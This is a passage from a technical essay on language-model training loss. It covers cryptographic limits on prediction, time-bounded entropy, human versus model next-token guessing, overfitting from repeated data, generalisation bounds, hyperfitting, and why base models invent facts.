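Yudkowsky's argument that such abilities would lower the loss is sound, but training may never produce them. One reason is that text that requires them is rare. Suppose one document in a million contains a hash followed by a password, and the password is one of a million equally likely ones. Reversing the hash would save about 20 bits on that document. If each document has 1,500 tokens, the average saving across all documents is about 0.00000001 bits per token, far less than a model would gain from predicting commas slightly better.

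Another reason is that gradient descent relies on small improvements, and partial progress on this task barely lowers the loss. A model that ignores the hash and spreads its probability evenly over the million passwords has a loss of 20 bits. A model that has somehow learned to test 1,000 of them against the hash finds the right one once in a thousand times, which lowers its average loss by only about 0.02 bits.

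A reply to the essay illustrated this with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption. A player trained on this game would choose at random and win a third of the time, and we would learn little about that player from the difficulty of playing perfectly.

In the discussion below the essay, one critic compared the hardest predictions to guessing lottery numbers, which some people attempt but nobody can do. The same critic divided human errors into systematic ones, which a model may predict most easily by reproducing the process that caused them, and random ones, which are as unpredictable as the lottery. Another critic saw no reason to think that current architectures, at any realistic size, could come close to perfect prediction.

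A critic disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the task of a GPT is harder than "being an actual human", objecting that the human brain also predicts its sensory input and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet. Tasks can be compared only at stated levels of performance, and on that basis neither people nor GPT-4 do better, because people can't do GPT-4's task at GPT-4's level and GPT-4 can't do theirs at human level. Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming only that human abilities are not enough to solve the prediction task, so human ability is not a ceiling.

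Defenders of the essay added that its argument only requires the loss to keep falling as models improve beyond the human level, even if they never reach the minimum. Whether it falls enough to matter depends on the kind of text, and hashes are the worst case. Results sections are much better, because partial knowledge lowers the loss. If a model has no idea whether a drug will help, its loss is 1 bit on the sentence that reveals the answer. If it can predict such results correctly 80% of the time, and assigns its predictions 80% probability, its average loss is 0.72 bits. Each improvement in its knowledge of medicine lowers the loss a little further, and the model can keep improving beyond what any of the researchers knew when they began the study.

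### A megabyte from a 256-bit key

With hashes, a feasible predictor's loss can stay about 20 bits per password above the source entropy. The gap can be far larger with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits that no efficient program can tell apart from coin tosses. Equivalently, no efficient program that sees the first part of the string can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

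Suppose someone picks a random 256-bit key, feeds it to such a generator and publishes a megabyte of the output, which is 8 million bits. The key determines the whole output, and there are only $2^{256}$ keys, so the source entropy of the megabyte is at most 256 bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could get its expected total loss down to that entropy. It would list the output of every key and cross off the keys that conflicted with the bits it had seen. Each new bit would eliminate about half of the remaining keys, so after roughly 32 bytes only one would be left, and the predictor could predict the rest of the megabyte with zero loss.

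No real computer could do this, because testing every key would take more than $10^{45}$ years even at a trillion trillion keys a second. An efficient predictor without the key can do no better than give each bit a probability of one half, for a loss of about 8 million bits. That exceeds the source entropy of 256 bits by 7,999,744 bits.

Fortnow proves that any feasible predictor that does at least as well as even guessing on the output of a secure generator must give almost exactly the same probabilities as even guessing. A cleverer feasible method therefore would not do meaningfully better. The proof assumes that the predictor never gives any string an extremely small probability, which softmax ensures in practice. Without that assumption, a slightly weaker version of the result holds. The result depends on the existence of secure generators, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

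A good predictor may exist and be small enough to run, yet be impossible to train efficiently. Imagine a collection in which every line contains a scrambled number followed by the original, all scrambled with the same secret key. A small program with the key built in could unscramble each number and predict the second half of every line with certainty. A model with that program in its weights could run quickly and would have no extra loss on those halves. But Fortnow notes that no efficient training procedure could find those weights from the examples, since finding them would break the cipher.

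Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss on ordinary text comes from words that follow from the context by a calculation too long for the model. Encrypted files, passwords and hashes make up a small share of the web. But when a model's loss on news or fiction levels off, we can't tell from the loss how much is due to such calculations and how much is due to words the writer could freely have chosen otherwise.

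### Entropy for a predictor with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to describe what remains unpredictable for someone with limited computing power. Let $X$ be a dataset and $\mathcal{P}_T$ the set of all programs that can calculate probabilities for it within a time limit $T$. Each program $P$ has a length $|P|$ in bits and an expected total loss on the data. The best program is the one that minimizes the sum:

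$$P^{\ast} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The *time-bounded entropy* is the expected loss of this best program, and it measures how random the data look to a predictor with that much time. The *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", is the program's length, and it measures how much structure such a predictor can usefully extract. As with compressors, counting the program's length stops the program from simply containing the data.

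A string of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best available program is a very short one that always gives even odds. Output generated from a secret key scores the same on both measures, although its true entropy is tiny. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low on both.

Finzi and colleagues illustrated the distinction with three update rules of the same kind as Rule 30. They gave language models a random starting row of 64 cells and had them predict the row after 48 steps. The rules contain no randomness, so the source entropy of the answer, given the starting row, was zero in every case.

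| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Repetitive | Low | Low |
| Rule 30 | Chaotic | As high as possible | Close to zero |
| Rule 54 | Partly orderly | Medium | High |

The models soon reached their best loss on Rule 15 and made no progress on Rule 30. Their loss on Rule 54 kept falling slowly as they learned more about the patterns.

No one can search all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. If a model trains on a billion tokens and its loss averages 0.5 bits per token above the final value, the estimate is 500 million bits. This estimate relies on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method, which trains a second network on text sampled from the first, usually gives values several times smaller, but the two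 methods mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a later paper, notes that neither method provides a signal that developers could compute for each batch of data with little compute and use directly to train a network.

Under these definitions, whether a loss is irreducible can depend on the compute budget. The source entropy is a lower bound for every predictor. Time-bounded entropy is the loss that remains for the best program within a given budget, and it typically falls as the budget grows, while epiplexity rises. Some of what a small model can't predict is structure that a larger model can learn. But the secret key example shows that for some data, the time-bounded entropy would stay near its maximum at every feasible budget. The constant in a fitted scaling law could therefore include a good deal of uncertainty that is irreducible only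 in practice.

More computing power doesn't always reveal more structure. In another test with Rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more about the moving patterns the rule produces as computing power increased. Above a certain level, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably because it had learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, since the rule is much shorter than a description of the patterns it produces. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases unusual. In principle, a simulation of physics might be a short program that predicts natural data, but it would need far more computation than anyone could perform.

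They also compared real datasets under the same time limit. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess game records and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random for the models. Even in the text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

A model can have a higher loss and still learn more. When Finzi and colleagues put the final board position before the moves of each chess game, predicting the moves required inferring how the game had reached that position. Models trained this way had a higher loss than models given the moves first, but they also had higher estimated epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model has learned. After further training on other chess tasks, they matched the moves-first models on puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues caution that the structure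 a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task.

### People against language models

People are much worse at next-token prediction than a small language model that can barely write a coherent page, which suggests that prediction does not require understanding in any simple sense. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which players read a passage of web text, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and went on to the token after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses, and 29% were correct.

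GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, got 56% right on the same kind of text. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice made little difference.

Part of the gap may come from the tokens, which often split words in ways unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They weren't sure why, and the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies language models estimate more accurately than people do.

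Guessing the likeliest token is not quite the task that models train for, so a second experiment estimated human loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but comparing two is manageable. If $h(x \mid c)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$ in context $c$, then the probability of the correct token $y$ follows from such comparisons:

$$h(y \mid c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

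The researchers drew the competing tokens from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, so that most comparisons involved plausible candidates. They then corrected the sum for this choice. The 54 participants chose among 11 levels of confidence from 1% to 99%. Their estimated perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's.

This second result is less reliable. Some players found the scoring confusing, people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities, and a few overconfident answers raise the loss a lot. The data also covered only 120 positions in the text. But not all the method's errors favoured the models, because with few samples it tends to underestimate any predictor's loss. An older, much-quoted estimate put human perplexity at 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues reject it because it came from ratings of how human various sentences seemed, which earlier researchers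 had converted to perplexity by extrapolating far beyond their data.

The comparison was also uneven, because the models had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the players had practiced for a few hours at most. That limits what the result implies about human learning, but the result still counts against the idea that low loss tracks intelligence in general. The players understood the passages better than GPT-Neo-125M did by any ordinary standard, yet predicted them worse.

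Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by comparing prediction with writing. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones, and so must track spelling habits, formatting, the frequency of surnames and many other details that do not affect whether a text makes sense. A small model can gain more from thousands of such details than a person gains from following the argument.

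Bachmann and Nagarajan add that models may predict the next token better than people because they have more general knowledge, and that a system can outperform people at this task and still be poor at planning. On a detective novel, GPT-Neo-125M would probably have a lower average loss than an attentive human reader, but the reader would be more likely to know who committed the crime.

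## What fitting the training data too closely does to predictions of new text

A language model whose training loss gets close to its lower bound usually predicts new text worse than it did earlier in training. When researchers train a model on the same text repeatedly, the loss on new text falls at first, often for 4 to 20 passes, and then rises while the training loss keeps falling. Models trained on each text only once mostly avoid this because they can't store enough of the training data.

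The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss. Overfitting means lowering the training loss in ways that raise the expected loss. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, or as nearly as the model allows. A model can overfit long before it interpolates, and some models that interpolate still predict new data well.

### A context with two continuations

Suppose tokens A and B follow a certain context equally often in the source of the text, but the context occurs only once in the training data, followed by A. The empirical entropy of the next token after this context is therefore zero, and training pushes the model's probability for A towards 1. The table shows the losses in nats when B has all the remaining probability.

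| Probability of A | Training loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.45 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 6.91 |

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.999 to the token it saw in training and 0.001 to another token that is equally likely in new text. Its expected loss on new text is half of 0.001 plus half of 6.91, or about 3.45 nats, which is five times the lowest achievable value of 0.69. Every further tenfold cut in the training loss adds about 1.15 nats to the expected loss, without limit.

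The model's accuracy hasn't fallen. If it only has to predict the most likely token, it predicts A and is right half the time, which is the best any predictor can do.

Accuracy gets worse if the single training example shows the less likely continuation, but by much less than the loss. In the earlier example, "tea" follows three times in four and "coffee" otherwise. A model that sees the context once and gives the observed word a probability of 0.999 will be right 62.5% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the best possible predictor. Its average loss is 2.59 nats, compared with 0.56.

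*StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a small language model trained to detect stigmatising statements about stuttering in Turkish text. Its held-out loss was lowest after 4 passes over the training data. Its F1 score, which depends only on which labels the model chooses, peaked after 11 passes, although it had changed little since the early passes.

The context in the A-or-B example appears again in new text, but long contexts almost never do. In principle, a model could be nearly certain in every training context and still give sensible probabilities everywhere else, like the model that stores past coin tosses and gives even odds for new dates. The harm therefore depends on how much the certainty a network learns in its training contexts carries over to similar new ones.

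### Image classifiers that fit random labels

Much of the theory of interpolation began with a puzzle about images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned all the training labels, but it classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly but classified 86% of new images correctly.

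*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for classical theory. The network had fit random labels, so it was not limited to representing fairly simple rules, which was the usual explanation for a small generalisation gap. Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting, was not the main reason for the network's success either, since adding two standard techniques raised its accuracy on new images only from 86% to 89%.

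In 2019 Belkin and colleagues named a related pattern double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. A model at the peak has essentially one way to fit the data, often an erratic one. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one of the smoother ones.

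Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that linear regression can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which they called benign overfitting. This requires inputs that vary strongly in a few directions and only weakly in the others, which must far outnumber the training examples. The model can then fit the noise through tiny adjustments in the many weak directions, where they hardly affect predictions for new inputs.

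### Why these results don't carry over directly

Those results concern accuracy or squared error, which both limit the penalty for a confident mistake. In the A-or-B example, a model that predicts A with complete certainty has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the best prediction. The expected squared error can't exceed 0.5 in this example, whereas the cross-entropy loss has no upper limit.

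Image labels also contain little noise. A photograph of a frog nearly always has the label "frog", so fitting the label exactly mostly means learning something true. Text is less predictable, and even an ideal predictor may have an average loss of around 1.8 nats per token, based on the refitted Chinchilla constant. A language model that interpolated its training text would have to fit this unpredictable part too. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the image labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

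The models also differ in size relative to their training data. The CIFAR-10 network had about 33 parameters per training image. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, so it was far below the size at which double descent would make test error start falling again.

### Training for a single pass

During a single pass through the training data, the recorded training loss stays close to the held-out loss because the model has not yet seen the text it is predicting. The gap would be small even if developers tested the finished model on its training text. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so memorisation could lower its average training loss by no more than about that amount. The gap could still be large on passages that occur many times in the training data.

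The answer is very different for a small dataset. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters could store about 1.1 billion bits. If it trained on 200 million tokens, it would have 5.4 bits of capacity per token, about twice the 2.6 bits of surprise in the earlier estimate. Such a model could memorise the whole dataset over repeated passes.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this combination in *Pre-training under infinite compute* because they expect text to become scarce. They cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

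### What repeated passes do

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 400 training runs, using models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over web text. Repeating the data a few times barely raised the loss on held-out text compared with training on the same amount of new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

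They summarised the results by asking how much fresh text the repeated text was worth. If $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

$$D' = U + U R^{\ast}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{\ast}}\right)$$

with a fitted $R^{\ast}$ of about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and 16 passes about 10.5. However many passes follow, the total never exceeds 16.

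The formula can describe diminishing returns but not overfitting, because $D'$ never falls as the number of passes grows. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that the formula underestimated the loss of some runs, such as those with 44 passes, in which the held-out loss began to rise partway through. Later studies have focused on this rise.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes, then rose while training loss continued to fall. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model with 134 million parameters trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.97 nats after about five passes and rose to 7.80 by the 32nd, an increase in perplexity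 from 144 to about 2,440.

How many passes are best depends on the size of the model relative to the text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with training on the same amount of fresh text. Across a grid of models with 23 to 361 million parameters, the extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on one quantity:

$$z = \frac{(\text{passes} - 1) \times \text{parameters}}{\text{distinct tokens}}, \qquad \text{extra loss} \approx 0.02\, z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}$$

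For a model trained for four passes over five distinct tokens per parameter (20 tokens per parameter in total), $z$ is 0.6 and the extra loss is only about 0.01 bits per byte, in line with the earlier finding that four passes do little harm. But if the amount of text is fixed, $z$ grows with model size. On one billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of web text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 at every size.

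Their results also show that repeating text can make predictions of new text worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher held-out loss than the single pass.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. In separate runs on seven sources, the loss on code had risen sharply by the 16th pass, while the loss on books had not started to rise. Repetition generally did more harm on sources with a more uneven distribution of tokens.

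### Delaying the rise

Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest held-out loss a model could reach when trained on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. With ordinary settings, adding more passes over the data or more parameters eventually raised the loss. The lowest loss they reached after tuning both was 3.75 nats.

The most important change was to the weight decay, which is usually set to 0.1 but worked best at 3.2 for the larger models. With weight decay tuned for each model size, larger models again did better than smaller ones. This matches the theory for regression, where well-chosen regularisation removes the peak in double descent. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43.

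Training several models separately and averaging their logits, a method called ensembling, lowered the loss further. An ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each had a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17. The standard method would need an estimated five times as much text to match that loss.

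Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for the success of ensembles. In their theory, which uses a simplified model and squared error, the loss of an ensemble of $E$ models is

$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the average squared error of one model, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. If all the models made the same mistakes, these would be equal and averaging would not reduce the error. When the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, which is where double descent peaks, $C_{\text{self}}$ keeps growing late in training but $C_{\text{cross}}$ stays bounded. The growing errors differ from model to model, so they largely cancel in the average.

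This fits what Kim and colleagues found: the best members of a large ensemble had made twice as many passes over the training data as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each member was therefore more overfitted than a model meant to be used alone.

An ensemble takes more computing power to run than a single model, but a single model trained partly on the ensemble's output can perform almost as well. Kim and colleagues generated text with their eight-model ensemble, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original training text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble.

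In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found large gains from changing details that developers usually choose for a single pass over the data. The table shows the lowest held-out loss for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on one billion distinct tokens. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| Training method | Lowest held-out loss | Reached after |
|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences per update | 3.124 | 8 passes |
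| 64 sequences per update | 2.977 | 20 passes |
| Documents combined into new sequences on each pass | 2.971 | 24 passes |
| Shared input and output embeddings, with weight decay | 2.946 | 32 passes |

Small batches probably help because each update uses fewer examples, which adds noise that makes it harder for the model to fit the details of particular texts. Together, these changes raised the best number of training passes from 40 to 240 for a model with 153 million parameters.

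The method is slow because small batches require many more sequential updates. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens might need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss.

Another approach is to change the text slightly on every pass, so that no example is repeated exactly. In the Korean experiment, replacing random tokens lowered the best loss from 4.97 to 4.84 and the loss after 32 passes from 7.80 to 6.42. Chai and Xiong varied how the tokeniser split the words, which raised the held-out loss slightly for up to 4 passes but clearly lowered it for 8 or more.

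Diffusion language models are ordinarily trained in a similar way. They learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, so each pass over a text presents a different problem. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes work in which such models learned much more from each distinct token than next-token predictors did. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore tests which of the diffusion models' random changes reduce overfitting in an ordinary next-token predictor. Without any such changes, the predictor's held-out loss was lowest near the 16th pass and rose steadily afterwards.

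### Training loss close to zero

Most of these runs stopped well short of interpolation. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They gave every model of a given size the same total number of training tokens, 20 per parameter for ordinary models, but varied how many of those tokens were distinct. One model with 80 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens in total, in 512 passes over about 3 million distinct tokens, and its training loss fell below 0.01. A model with 200 million parameters reached the same level after 160 passes over about 25 million tokens.

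Held-out loss was slightly higher with 8 passes than with one, and it rose sharply beyond 64. Part of the difference arose because runs with more passes had fewer distinct tokens to learn from. But overfitting also appeared within single runs at high repetition, where training loss fell rapidly towards zero while held-out loss rose.

However, the held-out loss peaked at a certain number of passes and was lower again at higher numbers. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found a similar peak when only 10% of the training tokens came from repeated documents and the rest were fresh. Hernandez and colleagues, who had seen this pattern in 2022, suspected that the worst case is a set of documents small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to use up much of its capacity, which a tiny set doesn't do however often it is repeated.

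That explanation doesn't apply directly when the whole training set repeats, because there is no fresh text that also needs the model's capacity. Perhaps a model trained on very little text memorises it early, after which the gradients almost vanish and the weights change little.

Jha and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few for each token. With fresh text, these models did better than ordinary ones that used the same number of parameters per token. With repeated text, they overfitted sooner, and at 32 passes they did worse than the ordinary models. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those idle for a given token. The idle parameters may have provided extra room for memorisation.

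Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the damage from repeating the training text many times. Weight decay made no measurable difference, but Jha and colleagues tried values only up to 0.4, so this result may not contradict the findings of Kim and colleagues, whose best values were between 0.8 and 3.2. No method Jha and colleagues tried did as well as training on the same total amount of fresh text.

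A model can still improve or write well after its held-out loss rises. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes begin to solve new problems long after they have fitted every training example, which researchers call grokking. Language models trained to near-zero loss on a small set of texts can also still write well, which is called hyperfitting.

### What generalisation bounds prove

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the generalisation gap using properties of the model, the training method and the data. Many classical bounds rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments could fit random labels perfectly, so the measure takes its highest value and the bound allows any gap. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard bounds usually fail in this way for large language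 models, mainly because the models have so many parameters.

Bounds that count the bits needed to write the model down work better. Suppose that a model takes $b$ bits in a format fixed before training, that the loss on any token lies within a range of width $\Delta$, and that the training data contain $m$ tokens. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap} \le \Delta \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

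Bounds of this form originally required independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues proved a version that allows dependent tokens. They compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters to reduce $b$, and obtained informative bounds for them.

A rough calculation shows why the amount of distinct text matters. If all logits lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the loss on a token can't exceed 31.5 nats. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes 128 billion bits to store, and if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the gap between its training loss and its loss on new text is at most about 1.7 nats. This limit is loose but informative, because guessing evenly among all the tokens would give a loss of 11.5 nats. For a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million training tokens, the limit is about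 91 nats, which rules nothing out because the loss can't exceed 31.5 anyway.

The theorem for dependent tokens limits how much worse the model would do if someone kept the contexts in the training data and drew a new next token for each, as in the A-or-B example. It doesn't apply to contexts that the model has never seen.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* replaces the length of the model with the mutual information $I$, the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the training data. With $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens each, the average gap is at most

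$$\big(2B(1+2\rho) + \ln d\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I}{2NT}}$$

where $B$ is the largest size of any logit, $\rho$ the number of tokens in the context and $d$ the size of the vocabulary. The quantity $\tau$ is larger when the text takes longer to "forget" its past. The theorem doesn't require the model to be capable of matching the source, but it does assume that each token depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones, and that the weights and logits stay within fixed limits.

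For a large language model this bound is far too loose to be useful. The 8-billion-parameter model could memorise 29 billion bits of text. If $I$ is only that large, the context is 1,000 tokens, and $\tau$ has its smallest possible value of 4, the bound limits the gap to about 2,000 nats. A refined version removes the factor for context length but uses a larger $\tau$, and its limit is still at least 50 nats.

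The formula suggests that longer contexts could widen the gap, and the paper tests this on simplified children's stories. The gap widened as the context grew from 2 to 128 tokens. Over most of that range the held-out loss also fell, but the training loss fell faster. By contrast, when Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text many times in a row before moving on to the next, the gap between seen and unseen text almost disappeared, but the held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repetitions out.

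## What a model with the lowest possible loss would write

Without a prompt, a model at the lower bound on training loss would reproduce a random training document word for word. A model whose expected loss equalled the source entropy would write new text that no test could distinguish from the source's own, with the same kinds of mistakes. If all the text in the source were true, neither model would invent facts. Real base models reach neither bound and do invent facts. Their long texts also tend to drift because small prediction errors add up.

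### Sampling from a perfect fit

A model with the lowest possible loss on the example corpus of 10 billion distinct documents divides all its probability equally among them, so sampling from it without a prompt returns one of the documents word for word. If a document appeared a thousand times in the corpus, the model would produce it a thousand times as often as a document that appeared once.

Greedy decoding would produce the same document every time, because it would always take the most common first token, then the most common token after it, and so on.

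If the prompt is the opening of one or more training documents, the model continues with one of them. For any other prompt, the training data leave the answer undefined. The probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{q(xy)}{q(x)}$$

and for a prompt that opens no training document, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Strictly, even a sentence from the middle of a training document is a new prompt when it stands alone, because in training it always followed the rest of the document.

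A real network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the fraction is defined, but the training loss barely constrains its value. Two networks equally close to the bound could respond to the same new prompt differently, one with sensible prose and the other with gibberish. What a network writes depends on its architecture, training method and initial weights.

### Hyperfitting

No large model can store its whole training set, so the nearest experiments drive the loss towards zero on a small dataset. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models and trained each one further on 2,000 256-token passages of fiction for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero.

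They then gave the models the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC news, and had them write the next 224 by greedy decoding. Paid annotators compared each continuation with the original. The table shows how often they rated the model's version at least as good as the original, and the model's perplexity on the openings.

| Model | Rated at least as good, before | After hyperfitting | Perplexity, before | After hyperfitting |
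|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 34.3% | 245 | 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 45.2% | 34 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 42.9% | 36 | 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 52.4% | 29 | 255 |

The ratings rose sharply even though the models became much worse at predicting new text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the loss on the openings rose from 3.6 to 6.0 nats.

Part of the improvement comes from how badly ordinary base models do under greedy decoding, which tends to make them repeat phrases in loops. When the original 8-billion-parameter model instead sampled at random from its more probable tokens, it scored 38.5%, much closer to the hyperfitted model's 42.9%. The two were level on shorter continuations.

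The hyperfitted models rarely recited their training text. Fewer than 2% of their outputs shared more than 10 consecutive tokens with the 2,000 training passages, though the longest match was 40 tokens. Carlsson and colleagues tried a filter that interrupted the model whenever its last five tokens matched those passages, and the ratings hardly changed.

The perplexity rose because the models had come to put nearly all the probability on a single token at every position, as in the A-or-B example. In one news text, a hyperfitted model gave "Manchester" a probability near zero, then gave "United" 92.8% after that word appeared. Neither word occurs in the 2,000 passages, so the model must have learned the phrase in pretraining.

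Near-zero training loss therefore did not determine how the models responded to new prompts, and pretraining strongly influenced those responses. Carlsson and colleagues also found that training the same model on the same passages in a different order changed its top prediction on new text at about 30% of positions.

The experiment falls far short of memorising an entire training corpus. At 2.6 bits per token, the 2,000 passages contain about 1.3 million bits of surprise, less than 0.01% of what an 8-billion-parameter model can store. Memorising them left almost all earlier learning in place, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about 1 percentage point for DeepSeek and about 6 for the smaller Llama model.

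### Explanations of hyperfitting

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Suppose two models both give that token 0.3. The first gives 0.4 to a token that would start a loop, while the second divides the remaining 0.7 among many acceptable tokens. Their losses are identical, but greedy decoding picks the looping token from the first model and the actual next token from the second.

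Carlsson and colleagues hypothesize that a model with near-zero training loss cannot rank a bad token first, and that the model learns to rank acceptable tokens first in general. They call this top-rank encouragement.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, reproduced the effect on several models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 samples and 260 passes. They first tested whether hyperfitting only does what a lower temperature does. When they lowered the temperature of the original TinyLlama until it was as confident as the hyperfitted version, 60% of its token pairs were still repeats, against 14% for the hyperfitted model. Under greedy decoding this result was almost inevitable, since temperature never changes which token ranks first.

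The hyperfitted model chose a token that the original model had not ranked first at about 40% of steps, and the original had ranked about 13% of its choices below tenth. Adding a fixed bonus for the 500 tokens that hyperfitting promoted most made repetition worse, so the change in rankings must depend on context. Most of that change occurred in the network's last layer.

The effect did not carry over fully to every model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, hyperfitting all the weights cut repetition only from 66% to 65%, although training small add-on matrices in the last five layers cut it to 21%. Li and colleagues also note that their main measures capture variety of wording, which is weak evidence of whether the text is coherent or true.

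### Text indistinguishable from its source

When the loss equals the source's entropy, the KL divergence is zero, so the model gives every text its true probability. Its output has the same merits and faults as the source, in the same proportions. If 2% of the source's pages about a battle give the wrong year, 2% of the model's will too. The model misspells words, contradicts itself and writes advertisements as often as the source does. Given an exam question, it might write the next question on the paper instead of an answer, because exam questions often follow one another in the source.

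If the source contains only true statements, the true probability after "Mia Holdner was born on" is 1 for her real birthday and 0 for every other date. A model whose loss equals the source entropy would have to assign probability 1 to the correct birthday of everyone the source might mention, including people who never appear in the model's training data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that neither ideal model would make errors if the training data had none, because one only repeats true statements and the other has learned them all. But the first predicts new text poorly, and the second would need a prohibitive amount of training data.

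### Why base models invent facts

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, its best prediction gives each of 365 dates an equal probability, for a loss of 5.9 nats. A date sampled from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365, even though the prediction is as good as the available information allows.

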